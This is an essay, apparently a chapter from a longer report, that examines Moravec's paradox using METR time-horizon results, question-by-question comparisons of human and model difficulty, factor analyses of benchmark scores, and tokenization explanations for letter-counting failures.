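Mathematics has gone as Erdil expected, judging by the Olympiad results of 2025 and 2026, and robots have not replaced plumbers. But Olympiad problems are short and have known solutions, so solving them is only part of what mathematicians do. The evidence on open-ended research is more mixed, as Ethan Mollick's experience with the 182-page economics paper suggests.

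Erdil deserves only modest credit for the mathematical result. He predicted an order but gave no dates, and he did not say how much of a job AI must do before it counts as partly automated. Chatbots could already write code and fluent English in 2024, so someone who had never heard of Moravec could have made much the same list by assuming that recent trends would continue. The forecast also cannot show whether evolution or the availability of data explains the order. The internet contains enormous amounts of text and code but few records of what a plumber's hands feel, so a theory based on data alone would also predict that plumbing is automated late.

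### Four kinds of task

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. To test it, researchers would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then see whether the two are negatively related. He thinks the paradox seems true because researchers pay attention only to tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse.

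| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like those in the top left every day, and no one writes about them. The problems in the bottom right are so hard that researchers make almost no progress and tend to leave them alone. Soccer is interesting because people show that it is possible, and web search is interesting because it saves people so much work. If researchers think only about the boxes containing soccer and web search, they will see a strong negative relationship whether or not one exists.

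Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are $a$ tasks in each box where people and AI agree and $b$ in each box where they disagree. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is then

$$r = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

Suppose 150 tasks are easy for both people and AI, 150 are hard for both, 50 are easy only for people, and 50 are easy only for AI. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is then 0.5, so human difficulty is a fairly good guide to AI difficulty. If researchers discuss a tenth of the tasks in the first two groups and nine-tenths of those in the other two, they will discuss 15 tasks from each of the first two and 45 from each of the others. The correlation among the discussed tasks is −0.5, which looks like Moravec's paradox even though the correlation across all the tasks is positive.

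This argument shows that famous examples cannot establish the paradox, but it does not show that the paradox is false. The subtitle of Narayanan's essay calls it "neither true nor useful", but his evidence does not establish that it is untrue. A fair sample of all tasks may not exist, since anyone can invent endless new tasks for any of the boxes. The paradox can be tested on narrower sets of tasks, however. On the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used, ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to human difficulty, whereas the paradox would predict that it did better on the problems people found harder.

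Calling a task easy for AI is also ambiguous, because one system may do it well while another fails. A beginner can write a program that never loses at tic-tac-toe, but Andrej Karpathy found in 2024 that the best language models made senseless moves. Moravec was asking how hard it is to build *some* machine that does a task, while a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot wants to know what that particular system can do.

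### Was reasoning ever easy?

Narayanan also objects to the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec's examples included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that solved problems such as how to arrange blocks in a certain order. Such programs work well in closed domains such as chess, where a complete set of rules describes everything that can happen. They fail in open domains such as law or scientific research, where reasoning also requires common sense. The paradox counts common sense as hard for machines, so reasoning about the real world cannot be easy for them. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on the older abilities that people share with animals and is not a separate skill.

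This criticism applies more to the popular version of the paradox than to the people who first described it. Minsky said in 1982 that common sense takes more machinery than expertise. Moravec claimed parity with people only for "very narrow areas of rational thought", and warned that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Both would probably have agreed that a program good at chess was not ready to practise law.

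Language models have since made the objection less clear-cut. The systems that won Olympiad medals worked from problems in ordinary language and wrote out proofs, which STRIPS could not do. Mathematics is still a favourable case because people can check whether a proof is right. Narayanan points out that AI cannot get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments, as it can on millions of chess games. He also notes that medical reasoning is limited by the available medical knowledge. These are reasons to expect slower progress in law and medicine, but they have nothing to do with how recently people evolved the ability to reason.

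### What remains of the claim

Defenders of the paradox can give up the reversal and keep a weaker claim, that human difficulty is a poor guide to what machines will master next. Erdil starts from roughly this position, writing that difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines are weakly correlated at best. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Erdil still rejects the view that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles.

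Narayanan's point about selection applies to this version too. In the invented example, a long list of striking contrasts would have been compatible with a correlation of 0.5. Still, the weaker claim holds for the tasks people want forecasts about. Those are tasks on which experts disagree, since nobody needs a theory to know that a computer can measure brightness or that it will struggle to predict the stock market. Human difficulty has often been a misleading guide to these disputed tasks. The researchers who attached cameras to their computers chose stacking blocks expecting it to work, so selection cannot explain why they were wrong.

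### The record in vision, language and robotics

Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. In about 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly made programs much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind it already existed in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. But researchers were not yet using graphics processors, which can do the enormous number of calculations that training requires. This fits well with Moravec's explanation, which is based on computing power. It also counts against using the paradox as a permanent list of what machines cannot do, because within a few years vision no longer belonged on the list and people stopped citing it.

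The paradox makes no clear prediction about language. Young children learn to talk without apparent effort, and Pinker listed answering a question, along with walking across a room, among the hardest engineering problems ever. Moravec also once named language among the things computers were worst at. But language evolved recently, so Erdil finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. The same theory can therefore explain why AI would succeed at language, because it evolved recently, or why AI would fail at it, because people find it easy. Pinker's forecast about receptionists did badly here, since much of their work is answering questions.

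Robots that handle objects remain the best evidence for the paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec expected that machines of 2000 to 2010 would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, and he thought they would need about a billion operations a second. AI programs were already running at 500 MIPS by 1998, and the computing power he expected arrived on time without producing the robots. In January 2026, Narayanan could still ask whether people would get robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers. Computing power was therefore not the only obstacle. Erdil's theory of better algorithms and the simpler theory of missing data could both explain the remaining difficulty.

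Driving is a partial exception. It requires good perception and quick control of movement, and Narayanan reports that self-driving cars are now on public roads and are much safer than human drivers. But a car has only a few controls, and driving it mostly means avoiding contact with anything. Someone folding a shirt has to handle a soft object that changes shape with every touch. These tasks are too different for a single forecast about "movement" to cover both.

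### Alarm about reasoning and comfort about robots

The belief that logic is easy for machines can make superhuman AI seem closer. Narayanan says that many researchers generalise from AI's success at chess to running a company or even a government. He blames this reasoning for warnings of a white-collar "bloodbath" and for the fear that politicians and generals will soon have to leave important decisions to AI. Some people may well reason like this, though he gives no survey of how many do. Others expect rapid progress because test scores have risen quickly, and refuting Moravec's paradox would give them no reason to change their minds. Narayanan regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth, but he admits that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

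The same paradox can lead people to underestimate the risk from robots. If they believe that handling objects is hard for deep evolutionary reasons, governments may put off planning for lost manual jobs, and safety researchers may assume that AI systems will go on needing human hands. Similar reasoning would have failed for computer vision. In 2010, decades of disappointing results could have led someone to conclude that object recognition would stay hard, even though most of the necessary ideas had already been published.

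Narayanan does not think we need to predict such breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo, the self-driving car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. That left plenty of time to help drivers who might lose their jobs, though little of it was used. The argument is strongest for machines that someone has to build and install. But Moravec noted in 1998 that once one robot has learned a skill, its software can be copied to every other robot of the same kind, whereas each animal must learn for itself. If factories and warehouses already had suitable robots, a new skill could reach all of them in a single update.

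## How well human difficulty predicts AI failure

If Moravec's paradox is right, tasks that are harder for humans are easier for machines. Human and machine difficulty could also rise together, or be unrelated, as they were for ChatGPT 3.5 on Dreyfuss and Raux's school mathematics problems. Studies comparing the two task by task have reached different results, largely because they used different sets of tasks.

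### Measuring difficulty in human time

The best evidence that AI fails where people struggle comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AI on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds, while one of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

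METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do most of the longer tasks, and paid bonuses for finishing and for speed. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours. METR had no such times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their length.

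Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which $p$ is exactly 50%. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so the odds of failure rise by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, each time the length doubles. A system with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

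AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models, a correlation of about −0.9. METR suggests that longer tasks may have more steps at which something can go wrong. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 69-step task only half the time. If that explains the correlation, AI systems can fail more often on tasks that take people longer without thinking like people.

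### Why the relation is weaker for a single task

Part of this strength comes from the range of the tasks, which take from one second to 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate choosing a file from a full day of programming. Human time is much less informative about tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A curve with the average slope predicts a success rate of 59% on the shortest of these tasks and 44% on the longest. Those rates describe the group fairly well but give almost no indication of which tasks GPT-5 can do.

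Some of the remaining variation has known causes. Models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, such as when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information nobody had pointed out. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required guessing a hidden mathematical function when each test of a guess was costly.

The choice of tasks probably also makes the relation look stronger than it is. Most tasks in the largest of METR's three sets need no vision, because AI systems were relatively better at text. This was reasonable for tracking progress, but it left out many of the tasks on which people and machines differ most.

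How well human difficulty predicts AI failure also depends on whose time one measures. METR gave outside contractors a few repairs to its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Adding simple comments to 10 files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and AI systems failed the task in all 30 runs. That failure looks baffling given the maintainer's time but is unsurprising given the contractor's, because the systems' time horizons were then well under an hour. The contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas the AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

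Data are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were at least eight hours long, but it had measured human times for only five of those. In March, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true ones, so a task listed at eight hours could take two hours or 32. The longest listed times are also the most likely to be overestimates. Correcting for such errors might cut the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR considers this very uncertain. It now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

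Failures on very easy tasks also distort the results. The logistic curve gives them almost no probability, so when they occur the fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

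### The same human time in different domains

METR's 2025 comparison applied the method to existing benchmarks in other domains. The best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and one 50 times shorter, two minutes, for computer use. With a slope of 0.6 in both domains, its chances of success are:

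| Time a person needs | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 65% |
| 2 minutes | 97% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 20% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 3% |

In each column, the system does worse on tasks that take people longer. But it is more likely to complete a 10-minute software task (88%) than a two-minute computer-use task (50%). A researcher who mixed short computer-use tasks with longer software tasks could find no relation between human time and AI success, or even an apparent case of Moravec's paradox, although longer tasks are harder for the system within both domains. Test designers can also produce a reversal on purpose. METR notes that some visual puzzle tests, including ARC-AGI, consist of items chosen to be harder for AI than for people.

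The computer-use column is a rough estimate, because METR had only overall scores for these benchmarks and assumed the slope. Raw scores are consistent with the estimate, however. Tasks in the computer-use benchmark OSWorld took people a median of about 112 seconds, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. OSWorld's creators had earlier examined 550 failures and found that more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which people would hardly count as part of a task's difficulty.

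AI systems have improved at computer use since then, but METR found that their horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software and were roughly two years behind. If both keep growing at the same rate, the ratio between them won't shrink. In January 2026, METR (2026) still described horizons as differing between domains by orders of magnitude, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. There are also large gaps where AI systems do better than people, such as quickly finding a fact in a text that most people would need days to read.

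Even within one domain, some measures that resemble human difficulty are poor predictors of AI success. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to the price of the job, and METR could not explain why. The length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it, perhaps because a question about an hour-long video does not take many more steps to answer than one about a short clip. These results are only weak evidence against human difficulty as a predictor, because people can skip through a video and a client may pay more for an urgent job.

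### Comparing people and models question by question

The share of people who get a question wrong is a more direct measure of its difficulty than the time people take to answer it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared several families of language models with human participants. The models did better on questions that people found easy. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that users could count on them to answer without mistakes.

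Those models are now old. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer systems, including o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that work through a question at length before answering. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that the problems persist but not how common they are.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, using error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. These error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when the models answered almost immediately and 18% when they reasoned first (correlations of about −0.5 and −0.4). These correlations are much weaker than METR's −0.9, but the exam covers a far narrower range of difficulty than METR's tasks, which last from a second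 to 30 hours.

Human difficulty also mattered less for the best models. When the share of students who missed a question rose by 10 percentage points, the error rate of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reasoned first, rose by almost 9 points. For leading models that reasoned first, it rose by less than 4. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right in its strongest setting, so it made only about two mistakes, too few to show any pattern. Similarly, METR found that the time humans took on a set of graduate-level science questions predicted the failures of GPT-4 Turbo but was only weakly related to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

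The models wrote more when they reasoned about questions that students found hard, about 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) for each percentage point of human error. The correlation was 0.59, so human difficulty seems to have predicted how much the models wrote better than whether they were right. Reasoning did not always help. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students missed, there were 11 that Qwen3-VL-32B usually answered correctly without reasoning but usually failed with it. Those 11 are only about 5% of the easier questions, but someone who switched on reasoning to make the model more reliable on easy material would not expect it to cause new failures.

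Other recent comparisons range from close agreement to none. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday causes and effects. Gemma-4-12B resembled people most, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and theirs across question categories. A typical model would agree less closely, and category averages hide disagreements about individual questions. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions and found a correlation of −0.52 between a question's difficulty level, as rated for people, and the models' average accuracy at that level.

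In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. The small model Aya Expanse 8B solved 26% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 9% of those for which all three were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, departed from this pattern by solving 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group, and the researchers could find no single reason for this.

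*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined studies of AI systems that mark students' short answers. It found no reliable relation between how much human markers agreed with one another on a question and how well the systems agreed with them. Human markers may disagree because an answer is ambiguous or the marking rules are vague, while a model may make mistakes because of a child's spelling. Disagreement between markers is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but a school might well use it to decide which questions AI can safely mark.

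In these question-by-question studies, questions that were harder for people were usually harder for models too. Sometimes human and model difficulty were unrelated, but no study found that the questions harder for people were easier for models. Moravec's paradox therefore seems to describe contrasts between different kinds of task better than the order of difficulty within one kind.

### Relying on a system for easy tasks

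A company whose AI system completes half of its two-hour programming jobs can reasonably expect a higher success rate on 10-minute programming jobs. It should not expect the same on 10-minute jobs that involve clicking through a website, because the website jobs that the system completes half the time may be only a small fraction of two hours long. A higher average success rate also does not mean that the system will get any particular 10-minute job right.

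A few successful trials won't settle the matter. A system that fails 5% of easy tasks will still pass 10 in a row about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. A system that fails one task in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Asking a model where it will fail is not a reliable substitute for this testing. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that they could not predict their own limitations. Their estimates of which questions students would find hard also tended to agree with one another rather than with the students' results.

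## Whether the abilities of AI models rise together

A company that has tested an AI model only on programming may want to know whether it can also trust the model with contracts. If a job applicant does well on one test, that is a reason to expect good results on others, because human abilities tend to rise together (the positive manifold). Since 2023, several groups of researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

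The largest of these studies, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores correlated positively, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The results were much the same when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models.

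Later analyses also found a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), working at the South Korean university KAIST, analysed 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Krakauer used only 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors instead of one.

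| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors together) | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (one factor) | about 0.65 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) | about 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (one factor) | about 0.88 |

Burnell and colleagues reported their average correlation. The other three averages are rough estimates from the share of variance, assuming that all the tests in an analysis correlate equally. The correlations are easier to compare than the percentages, which depend on the number of tests. In people, the average is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac, so abilities seem to go together more closely among AI models than among people. Epoch AI likewise compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation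 of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

One part of the clustering assumption therefore holds for AI at least as well as for people. A model that beats other models at mathematics will probably beat them at programming too.

### Three factors or one

Burnell and colleagues called their factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text). The *ADELE technical blog* describes the three-factor and one-factor results as conflicting. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people and may have to look different for AI.

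That is a fair warning, but the conflict is smaller than it seems. If 27 tests all correlated at 0.56, the first principal component would explain 58% of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + 26 \times 0.56}{27} \approx 0.58$$

Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, an optional step that also made a general factor seem to disappear in chimpanzees. The three factors were still correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. The data are therefore compatible with a large general factor and several narrower ones, which is also how psychologists describe human abilities. The sample had only two more models than tests, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same factors.

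The weakest correlation was between reasoning and language modelling, at 0.22, and the true value could easily be zero. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict ordinary text worse (−0.50).

The trade-off did not affect every model. On the language-modelling factor, where the average model scores 0, the smallest GPT-3 scored −0.51 and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored −4.00, though their reasoning scores were almost the same. The largest instruction-tuned versions had by far the best reasoning scores in the study, and they predicted text slightly better than the largest GPT-3. Instruction tuning may have badly damaged language modelling in small models while greatly improving reasoning in large ones.

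A second factor also appeared in newer models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained about half the variance. Models that scored high on the second tended to do well at operating computers and office tasks, and poorly on images, video and very hard mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. This component was only borderline significant, but it matched what people generally took to be Anthropic's priorities. It looks more like the result of specialized training than a difference in underlying ability.

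### Whether the general factor has shrunk

Krakauer argues that the general factor among models rose and then fell. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among models released after that. Krakauer attributes this to developers all training larger models on more data at first, and then starting to specialise, for example by building reasoning models.

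The 64% figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for a significance test. In Krakauer's simulations, four unrelated tests gave a first component of 64% or more in one out of 20 samples of seven models. Samples of four models would reach 64% much more often, so this result is almost no evidence about how closely abilities were linked after late 2024. A comparison on five benchmarks, which shows a fall from 92% to 77%, is somewhat better evidence, but it has only seven models in each period.

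The fall could also be a ceiling effect. When every model scores between 90% and 95% on a benchmark, the differences are largely noise, so the benchmark correlates less with others even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. The best models were approaching full marks on several of these benchmarks as the share fell.

Krakauer also looked at what was left after removing the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average score. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. If the leftovers vary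 equally, their average correlation has to be

$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25$$

This is nearly what Krakauer found, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), which suggests that there are narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

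### Why models may improve at everything at once

Psychologists usually study the g factor in people who lived at the same time and did not learn from one another's test results. AI models, by contrast, are released over several years, and later ones tend to be better at everything. A sample that runs from GPT-2 to a recent Claude model will therefore show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, as Epoch AI warns.

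The trend over time explains only part of the general factor. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of Krakauer's five benchmarks, but after he removed the trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The trend affected Ilić and Gignac's results less, because half of the 2,415 models in their sample were less than about five months old.

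Their models differed greatly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The factor could still be real, since size may be the kind of common cause that Spearman and Jensen looked for in people. But if the factor mostly reflects size, it is a poor guide to how two models of the same size will differ.

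Shared training data could also produce the correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain history, chemistry and computer code. If students each read a different amount of the same encyclopedia, their scores in history and chemistry would rise together, even though knowing chemistry does not help anyone remember dates.

Developers also aim at the same benchmarks. The release of Gemini 3 included results on 19 of them, and a company that sees a weak score can train its next model to do better. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so developers can only improve a model at everything at once. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Abilities could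 then rise together without a shared mechanism, just as more expensive cars have both better engines and better stereos.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether abilities rise together because they share a deep cause or because developers happen to improve them all at once. Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, a pattern Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" and takes as slight evidence for the second explanation. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it rose with the others, that would favour the first explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual.

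### Uneven profiles that rise together

Even with a perfect general factor, a model's profile of abilities could differ from a person's. In this invented example, three AI models take three tests, scored in human standard deviations so that the average person gets 0.

| | Mathematics | Essay writing | Everyday planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Model 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

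If each model were half a standard deviation better than the last on every test, every pair of tests would correlate at exactly 1 and the first principal component would account for 100% of the variance. Every model could still be five standard deviations better at mathematics than at everyday planning. If three tests correlated at 0.5 among people and scores were normally distributed, the average gap between a person's best and worst results would be about 1.2 standard deviations. Fewer than two people in a million would have a gap of five or more.

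The two facts are compatible because they depend on different quantities. Model $i$'s score on test $j$ in this example is

$$s_{ij} = a_j + b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is how good the model is overall, and $a_j$ is how well this group of models does on the test compared with people. To calculate a correlation, researchers compare each score with the average of all the models on that test, so $a_j$ cancels out. But the gaps between one model's scores on different tests depend only on $a_j$. A factor analysis of AI models alone therefore cannot show whether their profiles resemble those of people, which requires human scores on the same tests.

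A general factor still supports useful predictions. If a fourth model scored 4.5 in mathematics, its predicted score in everyday planning would be −0.5, which would make it the best model yet at planning but still worse than the average person. Someone who took the general factor for human g would expect a model that good at mathematics to manage everyday tasks as well. METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. The horizons for software and computer use grew at about the same rate, but one stayed far shorter than the other.

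Profiles can also be even when there is no general factor. If three models scored (1, 1.1, 0.9), (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9, 1) on three tests, each model would do about equally well on all three, but the correlation between any two tests would be −0.5. So even if Krakauer is right that the general factor has shrunk, it doesn't follow that models have become more jagged.

### People and models on the same memory test

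Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models on the same tasks. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens one box at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the game continues until it has been in every box. The easy version has eight boxes, and the hard one has 12 boxes and two tokens. A perfect score is 1, and players lose points for tokens they fail to find and for opening boxes they could have ruled out.

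The ten models always received a full record of earlier moves. Eleven people played both with and without one, and were not allowed to take notes. They averaged 0.98 with the record and 0.90 without it, and blamed their mistakes on forgetting which boxes they had opened. Several models scored close to zero on the hard version when they saw the boxes as pictures, even though they had the record. Adding text to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, though the text contained no new information about the game. The researchers conclude that models have trouble using information they have already been given, whereas people struggle to remember.

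GPT-5 improved once it had the information in words, so its main difficulty was probably reading the pictures. This suggests a narrower explanation for at least some of the failures. Many of the weaker models' errors were of this basic kind, such as choosing a box that did not exist, while the stronger models mostly lost track of which boxes they could rule out. Neither problem resembles the human one, and people did about equally well with pictures and text.

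The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for people and for models. Besides the box game, they used a card-sorting test in which the player must discover a hidden rule that changes without warning. The human participants largely agreed on the order of difficulty, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of participants. Only Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) came close to the human order. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below, so some did relatively better on the versions people found harder.

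Yet the models' average scores on these tests and a set of pattern puzzles correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. As in the invented example, models that were better in general also did better here, but what was hard for most of them differed from what was hard for people.

The human sample was only 11 people, all between 18 and 29. Their near-perfect scores with the record are so far above the worst model scores that a larger sample would be unlikely to close the gap. The order of difficulty is less certain, because it depends on small differences between a few test versions. The two models that matched it were also the strongest, so later models may match it too. But the Korean exam results suggest otherwise, because how hard humans found a question predicted the errors of the best models less well than those of a small one.

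## Why AI abilities are uneven and whether the unevenness lasts

The general factor helps explain why one model beats another at almost everything, but not why so many models share the same odd profile, strong at mathematics and weak at errands. That profile comes from how developers feed text to the models, what they train them on and how they test them. Some of these causes are easier to remove than others, so how long a weakness lasts depends on its cause.

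### How "strawberry" lost an "r"

Language models, including some of the largest, used to insist that "strawberry" contains only two r's. A child can check the word letter by letter, but a language model doesn't receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, and gives the model a number for each one. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", as Rabe, Clymo and Dong show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Adding up the r's in the three tokens gives the right answer:

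$$1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

The model can't tell from the number that stands for "berry" that the token contains two r's. It has to learn this from other text and then add up the r's in each token. If it treats "berry" as having one r, it will answer "two" for "strawberry". It also has to learn the same spelling many times, because a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark can change how the tokenizer splits the word.

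Developers put up with this because tokens save computation. A model can write "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in 6 predictions with tokens but would need 25 with single letters, according to Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*

Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add them up. Extra training seems to teach something like this. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 words, but only 0.74% after Conde and colleagues trained it on examples of counting r's in other words. Its error rate for "m" also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%. Its error rate for "a" stayed near 13%, whereas a person who had learned to count r's could also count a's.

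Models miscount letters only partly because they can't see how words are spelled. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involve letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that models are mainly bad at the counting itself. In the best test of this, Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same text and gave one of them the spelling of every token. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, so it still got most of the words wrong.

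Some models may even have the right count but fail to report it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that small open models did about as well as guessing when made to answer in a single step. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct count from the models' internal states, and parts of the last layers made the correct answer less likely. The classifier's success suggests that the failure is partly one of performance rather than competence, though it doesn't prove that the models could have used this information.

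### What developers can train on

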